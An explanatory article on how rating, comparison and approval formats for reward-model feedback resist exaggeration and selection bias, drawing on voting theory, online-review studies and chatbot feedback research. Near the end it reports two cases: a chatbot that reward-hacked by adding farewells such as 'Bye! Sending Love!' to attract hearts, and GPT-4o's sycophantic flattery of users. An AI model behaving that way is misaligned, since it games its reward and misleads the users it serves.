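# Ratings, comparisons, rankings and budgeted scores as feedback for reward models, and how each withstands exaggerated intensity

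## Why averaged ratings reward extreme answers

A reward model is a model that gives scores to the answers of an AI system such as a chatbot. Developers train it on judgments from labelers, who may be people or other AI systems, and then use its scores to train the chatbot or to choose among its answers. Labelers can rate answers one at a time, compare two, rank several, or divide a fixed number of points among them. Some of these formats record how strongly a labeler prefers an answer. That gives the developer more information, but it also lets labelers gain influence by exaggerating, which means reporting a stronger preference than they hold while keeping its direction.

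Developers who train a reward model on ratings have to combine several people's numbers into one score per answer. They usually do this by minimizing squared error, the squared differences between the scores and the ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), for instance, trains its reward predictor on a loss that combines a squared-error term with a classification term.

Suppose $n$ labelers rate the same answer, giving $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the model can give that answer any score $s$. Training minimizes $\sum_i (r_i - s)^2$. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $-2\sum_i (r_i - s)$, which is zero only when $s$ equals the mean of the ratings. So if one labeler changes a rating by $d$, the score moves by $d/n$, no matter how far that rating already is from the others. Each extra point of exaggeration therefore moves the score by the same amount, and the labeler faces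 no penalty for it.

In practice, each average covers only a few ratings. With three ratings, a labeler who writes 5 instead of 3 on a five-point scale raises the average by two thirds of a point. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, had up to five annotators rate each sample and kept the three who agreed most. It also dropped the roughly 10% of samples where those three still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This limits how far an exaggerator can differ from the other annotators and still count, but it also discards honest disagreement.

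A reward model's parameters are shared between answers, so one rating also shifts the scores of similar answers. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, show that raters still have an incentive to exaggerate when the model is linear, because the fitted value at a rater's own data point always rises when that rater reports a higher number. Their proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but squared error also pushes a neural network's output toward the rating, in proportion to the gap between them.

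### A labeler who wants a particular score

Take a labeler who thinks an answer deserves a score of $t$ and wants the reward model to end up there. The other $n-1$ labelers average $m$. If this labeler reports $r$, the mean is $(r + (n-1)m)/n$. Setting that equal to $t$ and solving gives the best report:

$$r = n \cdot t - (n-1) \cdot m$$

If the result lies beyond one end of the scale, the labeler does best by reporting that endpoint, because each step toward it brings the mean closer to $t$.

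With ten labelers, a target of 6 and an average of 5 among the others, the formula gives $60 - 45 = 15$. The scale runs from 0 to 10, so the labeler reports 10. This brings the mean to 5.5, still short of the target but closer than the 5.1 that an honest 6 would have produced. A labeler whose opinion is only one point above the others' average therefore does best by giving the top rating.

The same formula can be written as $r = t + (n-1)(t - m)$. The best report is the honest one plus $n-1$ times the labeler's disagreement with the others, so only a labeler who already agrees with them has no reason to distort, and for everyone else the distortion grows with the size of the group. With three labelers and the same target and average as before, the best report is 8, which is exaggerated but not extreme. In general, a grade short of the ends of the scale is best only for labelers whose targets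 fall inside a window one $n$-th of the scale wide. With ten labelers and an $m$ of 5, that window runs from 4.5 to 5.5. With a thousand labelers, it is a hundredth of a point wide, so almost every labeler who disagrees with the others does best by giving the lowest or highest grade.

Labelers who work separately don't know $m$, but a guess is enough. If a labeler's dislike of missing the target is proportional to the square of the miss, their best report comes from the same formula, with the expected value of $m$ in place of the true one. A labeler who merely suspects that the others are too generous therefore has a reason to rate below their true opinion.

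Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, derive this best report for votes that a committee or a tax authority averages, allowing some voters to weigh more than others. They then examine what happens when everyone uses it. Hossain and Shah give an example of the smallest case, with two raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, one rater wants a score of 0.4 and the other wants 0.5. Honest reports give 0.45. The first rater can get exactly 0.4 by reporting 0.3. The second then restores 0.5 by reporting 0.7, the first answers with 0.1, and the second with 0.9. The first then reports 0, the lowest score allowed, and the second reports 1. Their reports are now at opposite ends of the scale, although the scores they wanted differed by only 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and neither rater can bring it closer to the score they want by changing their own report.

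In a larger group the resting point has the same character. Every strategic rater is at the bottom and still wants a lower score, or at the top and still wants a higher one, or has got precisely the score they wanted. With many raters of equal weight, Renault and Trannoy show, the outcome settles where the share of people who want a higher score equals the score itself, measured from 0 to 1. (This makes it a kind of median, a fact that matters for designing rules that resist exaggeration.)

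In their example, 60% of the group want scores spread evenly between 0 and 4 out of 10, and the other 40% all want 4. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 2.8. If everyone reports strategically, the 40% report 10, the rest report 0, and the mean is 4. The minority gets exactly the score it wanted because its members can exaggerate upward by six points, while the majority can exaggerate downward by only two on average.

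Renault and Trannoy prove that, for large groups, if the honest mean is $\mu$ on a 0–1 scale, the mean under strategic rating lies between $1 - \sqrt{1-\mu}$ and $\sqrt{\mu}$. On a 10-point scale, an answer with an honest mean of 5 can therefore end up anywhere from about 2.9 to 7.1, while one with an honest mean of 1 can fall only to about 0.5 but rise to about 3.2. Because the distortion is limited, they conclude that averaging remains defensible as a voting rule when opinion is moderate. That is reasonable for a committee that wants a compromise, but in reward model training, a bad answer that scores 3.2 instead of 1 may overtake a mediocre one.

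A single strategic rater can do a good deal of damage. In an example from Hossain and Shah, nine raters want a score of 10 and one wants 9. Honest reports average 9.9. If the dissenter reports 0, the average falls to exactly 9, and the total squared distance between the average and the raters' true opinions rises from 0.9 to 9. The error grows by a factor equal to the number of raters, which is, up to a constant, the largest factor possible when everyone rates the same item. Hossain and Shah find no upper limit on the factor in a regression that links different items through shared parameters.

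Squared error is not the only loss that rewards exaggeration. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example in which an algorithm fits a single constant to two data points with true values 2 and 0. Squared error gives 1, but if the owner of the first point reports 4, the result becomes 2, which is that owner's true value. The paper then proves that the same opportunity exists for any strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit, provided the model cannot fit every point separately. The growing slope creates the incentive because a report pulls harder on the fitted value the further it lies from it. Absolute error, which pulls equally hard at any distance and leads to medians instead of means, removes the incentive in the paper's setting. A minor change to squared error would not, because Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) show that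 any procedure close to ordinary least squares must be open to manipulation.

Dekel and colleagues considered raters much like today's labelers. Search companies paid them to score how well a web page fits a query, then trained a ranking function on the scores. In their hypothetical example, an animal lover might score the car maker's site far too low for the query "Jaguar" so that pages about the cat would rise, and a car enthusiast might respond by scoring it too high. Many ratings at the two ends of a scale, like the 1s and 5s that made up over 85% of ratings in the pilot of *IntelliAsk* (2026), don't by themselves show that raters exaggerated to sway the result.

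But the animal lover in that story cares about which page ranks first and has no target score for the car site.

### A labeler who wants a particular answer to win

A labeler who wants one answer to beat another has no $t$ to aim for, and so no reason to stop exaggerating. Voters are in the same situation under evaluative voting, where each voter grades every option on a common scale and the option with the highest total wins. In *Preference intensity representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) ask whether offering strategic voters a finer scale is useful.

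Their model needs three ingredients. Let $b_i$ be the grade a voter gives to option $i$, and $u_i$ the value the voter would get if $i$ won. The third is the pivot probability $p_{ij}$, which measures how likely options $i$ and $j$ are to tie for first place. A ballot only matters near such a tie, and the model takes the chance of swinging the win from $j$ to $i$ to be $p_{ij}$ times the difference between the two grades. The expected gain from a ballot, compared with staying at home, is then a sum over all pairs of options:

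$$E = \sum_{\{i,j\}} (b_i - b_j)\, p_{ij}\, (u_i - u_j)$$

The coefficient of the grade $b_i$ in the expected gain is $g_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}(u_i - u_j)$, which does not depend on the grades. The expected gain is therefore $\sum_i b_i g_i$, which is linear in the ballot. The voter should give option $i$ the maximum grade if $g_i$ is positive and zero if it is negative. A middle grade is never better than both extremes, and it ties with them only when $g_i$ is zero.

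Suppose a voter values three options at 10, 6 and 0, and thinks the middle one is equally likely to tie with either of the others. The middle option's coefficient is proportional to $(6 - 10) + (6 - 0) = 2$, so the voter grades it 10, like the favorite, instead of an honest 6. If the voter valued it at 3, the coefficient would be proportional to $(3 - 10) + (3 - 0) = -4$, and the voter would grade it 0 instead of 3.

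Núñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it is not a mixture of other available ballots and does not give every option the same grade, which would amount to abstaining. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the ballot (2, 1, 0) is not extremal, because it is the midpoint of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). If a voter's gain is linear in the grades, the gain from (2, 1, 0) is the average of the gains from the other two ballots, so at least one of them is at least as good. Suppose a large bloc of voters all cast (2, 1, 0). If half of them switch to (2, 0, 0) and half to (2, 2, 0), the totals and the chances of a tie stay the same, so nobody else has a reason to vote differently. Therefore, for any equilibrium with nuanced ballots, there is another with the same expected winners in which everyone casts extremal ballots.

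From here it is a short step to their main theorem. Call two voting rules strategically equivalent if every equilibrium under one has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about ties. Two rules that add up points are equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. The extremal ballots of a 0–10 evaluative vote give each option either 0 or 10. Divide by ten and they are the ballots of approval voting, where a voter says yes or no to each option. In large electorates, then, evaluative voting with any number of grades is strategically the same rule as approval voting. (By the same theorem, points under a fixed total reduce to a vote for one option.)

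The argument relies on the electorate being large. It treats the chance of a tie as fixed while the voter considers different ballots, and treats two points as exactly twice as likely as one point to change the result. Both assumptions are reasonable when thousands vote. Either may be false with only a handful of voters, and Núñez and Laslier show that their results can then fail.

In one example, seven voters grade three options from 0 to 2. Three voters want the first option and give it 2 points each. Two voters value the options at 0, 6 and 1. The remaining two like the third option best and give it 2 points each. One of them gives the other options nothing, while the other voter gives the second option 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability.

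For the two voters in the middle, the unique best ballot is (0, 2, 1). Its expected value is about 1.11 when ties are split evenly. Lowering the last grade to 0 reduces the expected value to 1, because the first option, which they like least, then wins outright two times in three. Raising the last grade to 2 also gives 1, because the third option then always wins and their favorite never does. The middle grade preserves all the useful ties. *Overstating*, an earlier working paper by the same two authors, adds that even in small electorates a finer scale does little to change which options can win.

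Although panels of three or five labelers are small, the exception also requires a labeler to know a great deal about the others' grades, which a labeler who works alone doesn't, and it requires at least three answers to choose from. With only two answers, widening the gap in favor of the preferred one can never backfire, however many people vote and however they grade, so the extreme ballot is always at least as good as any other.

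### From a strong minority to a head count

Suppose five labelers grade answers from 0 to 10. Three slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and two strongly prefer B. Their honest grades add up to 24 for A and 29 for B, so B wins because the minority's preference is stronger.

Suppose one of the three, who honestly grades A at 6 and B at 5, reports 10 and 0 instead. This raises A's total by four points to 28 and lowers B's by five to 24, so A wins. The labeler still ranked the two answers truthfully and exaggerated only the strength of the preference, from one point to ten. A reward model fitted to the average honest grades would score A at 4.8 and B at 5.8. Fitted to the new averages, it would score A at 5.6 and B at 4.8.

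If all five labelers exaggerate about A and B, the totals are 30 to 20, which is a three-to-two vote multiplied by ten. The form still offers eleven grades, but the procedure has become a majority vote, and each average now measures only the share of labelers who prefer that answer.

A majority vote at least treats labelers equally. Averaging is worse when only some of them exaggerate, because a candid labeler with a one-point preference has a tenth of the influence of a colleague who reports the same preference as ten points. The ratings then reflect willingness to overstate as well as quality, and the developer can't separate the two by looking at the grades.

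### What yes-or-no ballots still carry

Ratings can still be defended when there are three or more answers, because approval voting then differs from majority voting. A strategic voter must still decide whether to approve of the middle options, and that decision depends on how much the voter likes them. In the calculation above, a middle option worth 6 got the top grade and one worth 3 got nothing. Each ballot records only approval or disapproval, but the share of approvals across many ballots could still track intensity.

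Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, tested this by simulation. Each setting consisted of 2,000 elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. The voters saw a noisy poll, used it to estimate how likely each tie was, and approved of a candidate whenever the expected gain was positive, which is the same test as a positive $g_i$. Under approval voting, the candidate with the highest total utility won a high share of the elections, often close to 100%.

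Approval votes can reflect how strongly voters feel, even though voters don't record an intensity. In one setting, Lehtinen gave voters who ranked candidate x second a strong liking for x, and voters who ranked y second only a weak liking for y. The poll told voters only about first choices. About 87% of those who ranked x second approved of x, while 12% of those who ranked y second approved of y. The figure for the third candidate, z, was about 50%.

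The result depends on voters being unsure who is ahead. In one setting where Lehtinen made them extremely confident in their polls, all three tie probabilities were zero in 42% of elections. Voters then approved only of their favorite, and the outcomes matched those of an ordinary one-vote election with sincere voters. Lehtinen considers this much confidence unrealistic, since a poll of a thousand people would justify roughly fifteen times as much uncertainty. He also warns that rounding in the computation may explain part of the effect. The problem disappeared when voters had a more plausible level of doubt.

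In some settings, the candidate with the highest total utility won less often when the polls also reflected how strongly people felt. Voters who were sure that their favorite had lost approved of their second choice whether they liked it much or not, so their approvals no longer reflected the strength of their preferences.

The size and makeup of the group also affect efficiency. Efficiency rose as intensity became more closely tied to which candidate a voter ranked second, though only when voters weren't too confident. It was lower throughout with 21 voters than with 2,001. Lehtinen conjectures that in a large group, unlike a small one, individual quirks cancel out and leave the systematic differences in intensity.

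Labelers fit some of these conditions fairly well. A labeler who knows nothing about the other ratings has no reason to think one tie is more likely than another. When all pivot probabilities are equal, $g_i$ is positive exactly when an option is worth more than the average option, so the best ballot gives the top grade to every answer above the labeler's average and the bottom grade to the rest. Lehtinen classifies this behavior as sincere approval voting, and it also picked the best candidate most of the time.

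The small number of labelers and answers is a bigger obstacle. Three ratings per answer are far fewer than even the 21 voters in Lehtinen's small electorate, so labelers' quirks have little chance to cancel out. The annotators for *HelpSteer2* also rated only two responses to each prompt. A labeler who wants one ranked above the other has no middle option to approve or reject, so exaggerated ratings show only which response the labeler prefers.

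## What the J-shaped distribution of online reviews shows

A typical product on a shopping site has many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a chart of its ratings looks like the letter J. This shape could arise because reviewers exaggerate to move the average, or, even if every reviewer is honest, because people with moderate opinions don't bother to write. The difference matters when collecting feedback, because a rule that resists exaggeration doesn't recover missing opinions.

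Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of nearly 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. The average rating was close to four stars in all three categories, and between 72% and 78% of reviews gave four or five stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, more than nine in ten had more five-star than one-star reviews, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for about 90%. Ratings had two peaks even for products that averaged around three stars. That average usually meant that many buyers loved the product and some hated it, and only rarely that they agreed it was ordinary.

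To find out why, they gave a randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 students who did so gave ratings with a single peak and a mean of 3.12, with 3% at five stars and 7% at one star. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54, with almost half of its reviews at five stars and 17% at one star.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two biases. Purchasing bias raises the average because people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so many low opinions never become reviews. Under-reporting bias means buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than buyers who want to "brag or moan". The students' answers fit this, since those who felt more passionate about their review were also more willing to post it on Amazon, with a correlation of 0.62.

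The paper also rejects the idea that reviewers exaggerate, because so few students used the ends of the scale. That conclusion is too strong, since the students rated the CD at the researchers' request and had no shoppers to persuade. The experiment is good evidence that people don't give extreme ratings out of habit, but it can't show that they stay honest when they want to influence an average. It also covered only one CD, which the students hadn't chosen to buy.

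### How honest opinions become J-shaped

Suppose 1,000 people buy a product and their opinions form a rough bell curve with a mean of 3.35 stars. Everyone who posts a review rates it honestly, but people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

| Honest opinion | Buyers | Share who post | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 2 stars | 150 | 6% | 9 |
| 3 stars | 350 | 2% | 7 |
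| 4 stars | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| 5 stars | 150 | 40% | 60 |

The product gets 114 reviews. About 53% give five stars and 18% give one, close to the shares in the CD's Amazon reviews. Three stars is now the rarest rating, even though it was the most common opinion. People with high opinions were no more likely to post than people with low ones, but the average still rose to 3.78 because there were more fives than ones to begin with.

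Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, gives the general formula. If $\alpha_s$ is the share of customers whose opinion is $s$, $p_s$ is the chance that such a customer posts, and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance across all customers, then the share of reviews with rating $s$ is

$$\alpha_s \times \frac{p_s}{\bar{p}}$$

In the example, $\bar{p}$ is 11.4%, so five-star opinions appear 3.5 times as often as they should, and three-star opinions appear less than a fifth as often as they should.

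This can reverse the order of two products. Suppose a second product also has 1,000 buyers, of whom 50 think it deserves two stars, 350 three and 600 four. Their average opinion is 3.55, higher than the first product's. But with the same posting rates, it gets 46 reviews averaging 3.72, lower than the first product's reviews. A product that most people find fairly good then ranks below one that divides them, even though nobody misreported their opinion.

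Exaggeration could also have produced the first product's reviews. If 114 randomly chosen buyers had all posted, and enough of them had given extreme ratings when their opinions were mild, the chart would be the same. To distinguish exaggeration from self-selection, a researcher has to know what reviewers thought before they posted and what the buyers who didn't post thought.

### Comparing private opinions with public ones

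Karaman had that information for a large hotel group. Guests rated their stay privately in a survey, and some then posted a public review on the group's website. The hotel group also invited a random quarter of survey takers to post, which gave Karaman an experiment with almost 390,000 guests.

Among guests who received no invitation, those who privately gave 4 or less out of 10 were 5% of survey takers but 10% of reviewers. Guests who gave a 7 or 8 made up 30% of customers and posted about half as often as the average guest. An invitation increased posting at every level of satisfaction, but the increase was proportionally largest among guests with moderate ratings, and the resulting reviews matched the survey much more closely.

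The same data allow a test for exaggeration. The formula for the best report in an averaged vote implies that a guest who wants to move the hotel's average should post a rating further from that average than their real opinion. Karaman found that uninvited reviewers, who saw the hotel's current average while they wrote, tended instead to move their ratings toward it. Of those whose private rating was equivalent to one star, 40% posted something higher. Among invited reviewers, who didn't see the average while writing, 4% did.

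Some of that gap may have ordinary explanations. A guest who starts at one star can only move up, and the hotel pre-filled the invited guests' ratings, so many probably left them unchanged. Only about 2% of guests answer the survey, and an angry guest might already exaggerate there, since the hotel reads it. But if guests commonly exaggerated to influence other travelers, their public ratings should have been more extreme than their private ones. In Karaman's simulation of a typical hotel, the variance of uninvited reviewers' ratings fell from 0.90 in private to 0.77 in public.

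Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, looked for the pattern in over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They found it on many platforms, but its strength varied with how selective customers were about what they reviewed. They conclude that the main cause is "polarity self-selection", the greater tendency of people with extreme experiences to write a review.

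*What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) describes, in its survey of the evidence, an experiment in which participants who had to review their most recent product experience gave less extreme ratings than participants who could pick any past experience. Both groups had the same opportunity to exaggerate, but only the second could choose what to review, so the comparison isolates the effect of that choice well. People who review often, and so are presumably less selective about what they review, also give more moderate ratings. Fake reviews and genuinely extreme experiences also contributed to the extremity of ratings, but much less.

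Extreme distributions were less common on RateBeer, which has a 20-point scale, and MovieLens, which has a 10-point scale. A finer scale might encourage moderate ratings, but people who use a site to track every beer or film they try are also less selective about what they rate.

Schoenmueller and colleagues also show that self-selection makes reviews less informative. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, they suggest that platforms give more weight to people who review many products, or at least display how often each reviewer posts.

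Brandes and colleagues add a reason for the silence of moderates that has little to do with motivation: people forget, or turn to other things, and those with unremarkable experiences do so sooner. In their model, a customer posts in each period with probability $r$, and a customer who hasn't posted drops out for good with probability $\phi$. The share who ever post is then

$$\frac{r}{1 - (1-\phi)(1-r)}$$

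Suppose every customer who still remembers their experience has the same chance of posting a review in each period, $r = 10\%$. If customers with extreme experiences forget at a rate of 10% per period and those with moderate experiences at 50%, about 53% of the first group and 18% of the second eventually post.

They tested this with a European travel site, which sent customers a reminder email one, two, five or nine days after their trip. On any given day, customers who had already received a reminder wrote about 10% fewer extreme reviews than those who hadn't. A reminder doesn't give customers a new reason to be honest, so it is hard to explain the drop as a decrease in exaggeration.

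How much selection favors satisfied or dissatisfied customers varies. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) reports that when Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet, the extra reviews were more negative than those in the control group. In the hotels Karaman studied, the average rating was the same with and without invitations to review, and slightly too high in both cases.

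Together, these studies make the J shape strong evidence of selection but weak evidence of exaggeration. They don't prove that reviewers are honest. Selection makes exaggeration harder to see because most people who post already have extreme opinions, and a customer who thinks a hotel deserves one star can't exaggerate by rating it lower.

### Ratings inflated to spare the seller

Reviewers do misreport under one kind of pressure, but it pushes almost everyone in the same direction. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, but an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributes at least 35–45% of the increase in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards.

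Their explanation is that raters don't like to harm people by giving them low ratings. Suppose future customers avoid anyone with an average below 4.5. A buyer who thinks the work deserves four stars gives five to avoid hurting the seller. As more buyers do this, the average rises, customers start to regard 4.5 as poor, and even a small criticism becomes harmful. Eventually most sellers sit near the top of the scale and the ratings barely distinguish them. When the marketplace introduced a second feedback system, raters were candid while their answers were private, but their ratings inflated once the answers became public.

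Mutual ratings seem to have a similar effect. Brandes and colleagues note that platforms such as Airbnb, where hosts and guests rate each other, have an even larger share of extreme reviews than other sites, and that all the extra extreme reviews are positive.

A buyer who inflates a rating to protect the seller is misreporting, but isn't trying to outweigh other buyers, unlike a labeler who exaggerates to make one answer win. Inflation also makes sellers look more alike, whereas the labeler's exaggeration makes answers look further apart. Someone rating a chatbot's answer has no seller to protect, so the pressure to inflate is probably weaker, although a labeler who knows that a low rating will hurt a colleague may feel it.

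### Thumbs and hearts from chatbot users

Chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down resemble online reviewers more than hired labelers, because they don't have to respond, and most users don't. They can't exaggerate with a single click, which records only approval or disapproval. But strength of feeling still affects the result, because it helps determine who clicks and how often. A user who reacts to every answer has a hundred times the influence of one who reacts to one answer in a hundred.

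In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly.

Their training data labeled a response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so silence counted as a negative judgment even if the user was content and just closed the window. The researchers duplicated positive examples until they made up 10% of the data, which helps a model learn from rare events but doesn't show what the silent users thought. As a side effect, the reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals of harmful requests, because people seldom send hearts to a chatbot that has just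 refused them.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual change in the rate of Love Reactions. When Han and colleagues used it as one of three rewards in training, alongside helpfulness and safety, the version with the most weight on Love Reactions received 28% more of them in a live test. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, that is about three more per 10,000 messages. The chatbot became more positive and bubbly, its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and strong optimization led it to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract reactions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

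Hearts do carry some information about satisfaction, since users whose first-day reactions included a higher share of hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. Han and colleagues nevertheless warn against using the heart model alone. A reward model can predict an unrepresentative signal almost perfectly, but its accuracy is then weak evidence of how everyone else feels.

The best-known failure involving such feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.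 The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish that this was the J curve at work, with a few enthusiastic clickers deciding for everyone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The people who clicked may have liked flattery more than other users did, or most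 users may have liked it in the moment, in which case a perfectly representative sample would have rewarded it too. Neither explanation involves exaggeration, so a format that resists it would not have helped.

Some developers now give volunteered signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user kept chatting. It found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. It used only two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose examples for further training. The team considers it still an open question how to use such signals well as rewards in reinforcement learning.

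### Whether volunteered comparisons escape selection

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. This avoids some problems with thumbs and hearts. The user judges both responses to the same prompt, so a developer doesn't have to treat silence about one of them as dislike. The user also can't exaggerate how much better one response is, though they can still ignore the question.

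Suppose 100 users see the same two answers. Seventy slightly prefer A, and 30 strongly prefer B. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second respond, B wins by 15 votes to 7. All 22 votes are honest and each counts once, yet the majority's choice loses because its supporters cared less. Turnout could serve as a crude measure of intensity, but it also depends on free time, habit and how much a person likes giving feedback, and the developer can't separate these from the strength of the preference.

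Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, address a different weakness of these votes, which is carelessness. They propose drawing the two responses from two models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with average probability $\mu$, a given user chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who judges carefully. With $\mu$ at 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a user with an $\eta$ of 0.2 only 54%. After enough votes, an algorithm can estimate each user's $\eta$ and drop the careless ones.

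Their filter works on the people who vote, so it can't restore the opinions of those who don't. It may also remove some honest opinions, because the simplest form of the method assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style then looks like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when that assumption fails.

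Selection can also distort feedback when everyone takes part. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, study an organization that trains one model on many people's judgments but has time to ask each person about only a few items. Whoever assigns the items knows how people have judged similar ones. If Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe, giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one makes both answers more likely to be rated unsafe. Each person still does the same amount of work, each answer gets the same number of judgments, and everyone is truthful.

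In simulations with real judgments of chatbot safety and road hazards, such assignments often shifted the trained model's scores in the intended direction, though the size of the shift varied greatly. On one split of the chatbot data, the share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72%, while on another it rose from zero to 5%. One safeguard was to have a rule that ignored past judgments make half of the assignments. On the road videos, this shrank the gap between models steered up and models steered down by about 60%. Another safeguard, requiring each person to judge a set mix of content, helped on the videos but not on the chatbot responses.

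Comparisons are no safer than ratings in this respect. Liu and colleagues prove that some populations' honest comparisons can produce any pattern of majorities, depending only on who judges which pair. For three answers, their construction needs 27 people. When all of them judge every pair, each pair splits 15 to 12. If each person instead judges only one pair, with nine people per pair, whoever assigns the pairs can make any pair come out 7 to 2 for the majority's choice or 6 to 3 against it. They can choose each pair's result independently, even if the three results form a cycle.

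Comparisons are unevenly distributed among chatbot users even though no one assigns them, because users write their own prompts and decide which comparisons to answer. For example, votes on medical answers come from people who ask medical questions and choose to vote. A developer who wants to know what other users think can invite a random sample, as Karaman's hotel group did, and record who declines. Hired labelers have to answer every item they receive, so if their ratings cluster at the ends of the scale, it can't be because labelers with moderate opinions didn't respond.

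## Whether people who are asked to rate go to the ends of the scale

Under evaluative voting, a strategic voter should give only top and bottom grades. During the 2012 and 2017 presidential elections, French researchers tested whether real voters do this. After casting their official vote, people could fill in an experimental ballot at the same polling station, anonymously and unpaid, and more than half took part.

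### Experimental ballots at French polling stations

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports on a 2017 experiment in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy. There, 661 voters graded eleven candidates on a randomly assigned scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. Only 11.7% of the ballots on the shorter scale, and 4.5% on the longer one, contained no grades except the lowest and highest.

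Voters lose nothing by honestly grading a candidate who has no chance of winning, so the researchers also looked at the five major candidates alone. The shares rose to 18% and 8.7%, partly because five grades are more likely than eleven to all fall at the ends. Even these ballots may not be strategic, since a blank counted as a 0 and some voters really do see candidates as either excellent or terrible.

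Many voters didn't give even their favorite the top grade. Nearly everyone gave someone a 0, but only 83.5% gave anyone a 3 on the shorter scale, and 65% gave anyone a 5 on the longer one. On the longer scale, a voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 can shift the gap between two candidates by three points, while a voter who uses the whole scale can shift it by five. Baujard and colleagues object to long scales because voters who use them candidly lose influence to those who don't.

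Each participant also cast an approval ballot. Of those who approved of Emmanuel Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale and 73% did so on the longer one. Among those who didn't approve of him, the shares were 40% and 45%, although a strategic voter would have given such a strong rival a 0. Only 7% of the voters who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen gave her a middle grade, on either scale. People gave the lowest grades to a candidate they strongly opposed, but often gave a middle grade to one they could tolerate.

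The number of grades made little difference to the major candidates' scores, but more grades raised the scores of some obscure ones. Jean Lassalle got 5% of the maximum score under approval voting, 10% on the 0–3 scale and 12% on the 0–5 scale.

Negative grades had a larger effect. In Strasbourg, some voters used the grades 0, 1 and 2, and others used −1, 0 and 1. The researchers added a point to every grade on the second scale to make the two comparable. Jacques Cheminade, another little-known candidate, then averaged 0.14 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second, while Le Pen averaged 0.15 and 0.18. Cheminade overtook Le Pen on the second scale, apparently because voters were reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they knew little about.

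Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, describe a similar effect in 2012, when Le Pen came fifth of ten candidates with the grades 0, 1 and 2, and eighth with −1, 0 and 1. Blanks caused some of the change, because they counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other. (In 2017, the researchers counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale.)

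The 2012 experiment also included a 0–20 scale, which French schools use for marking. About 42% of the grades were 0, counting blanks as 0, but only 3% were 20. The other 55% were in between, most often 10. When the researchers merged the 21 grades into three, the distribution closely matched the one from the 0, 1, 2 scale.

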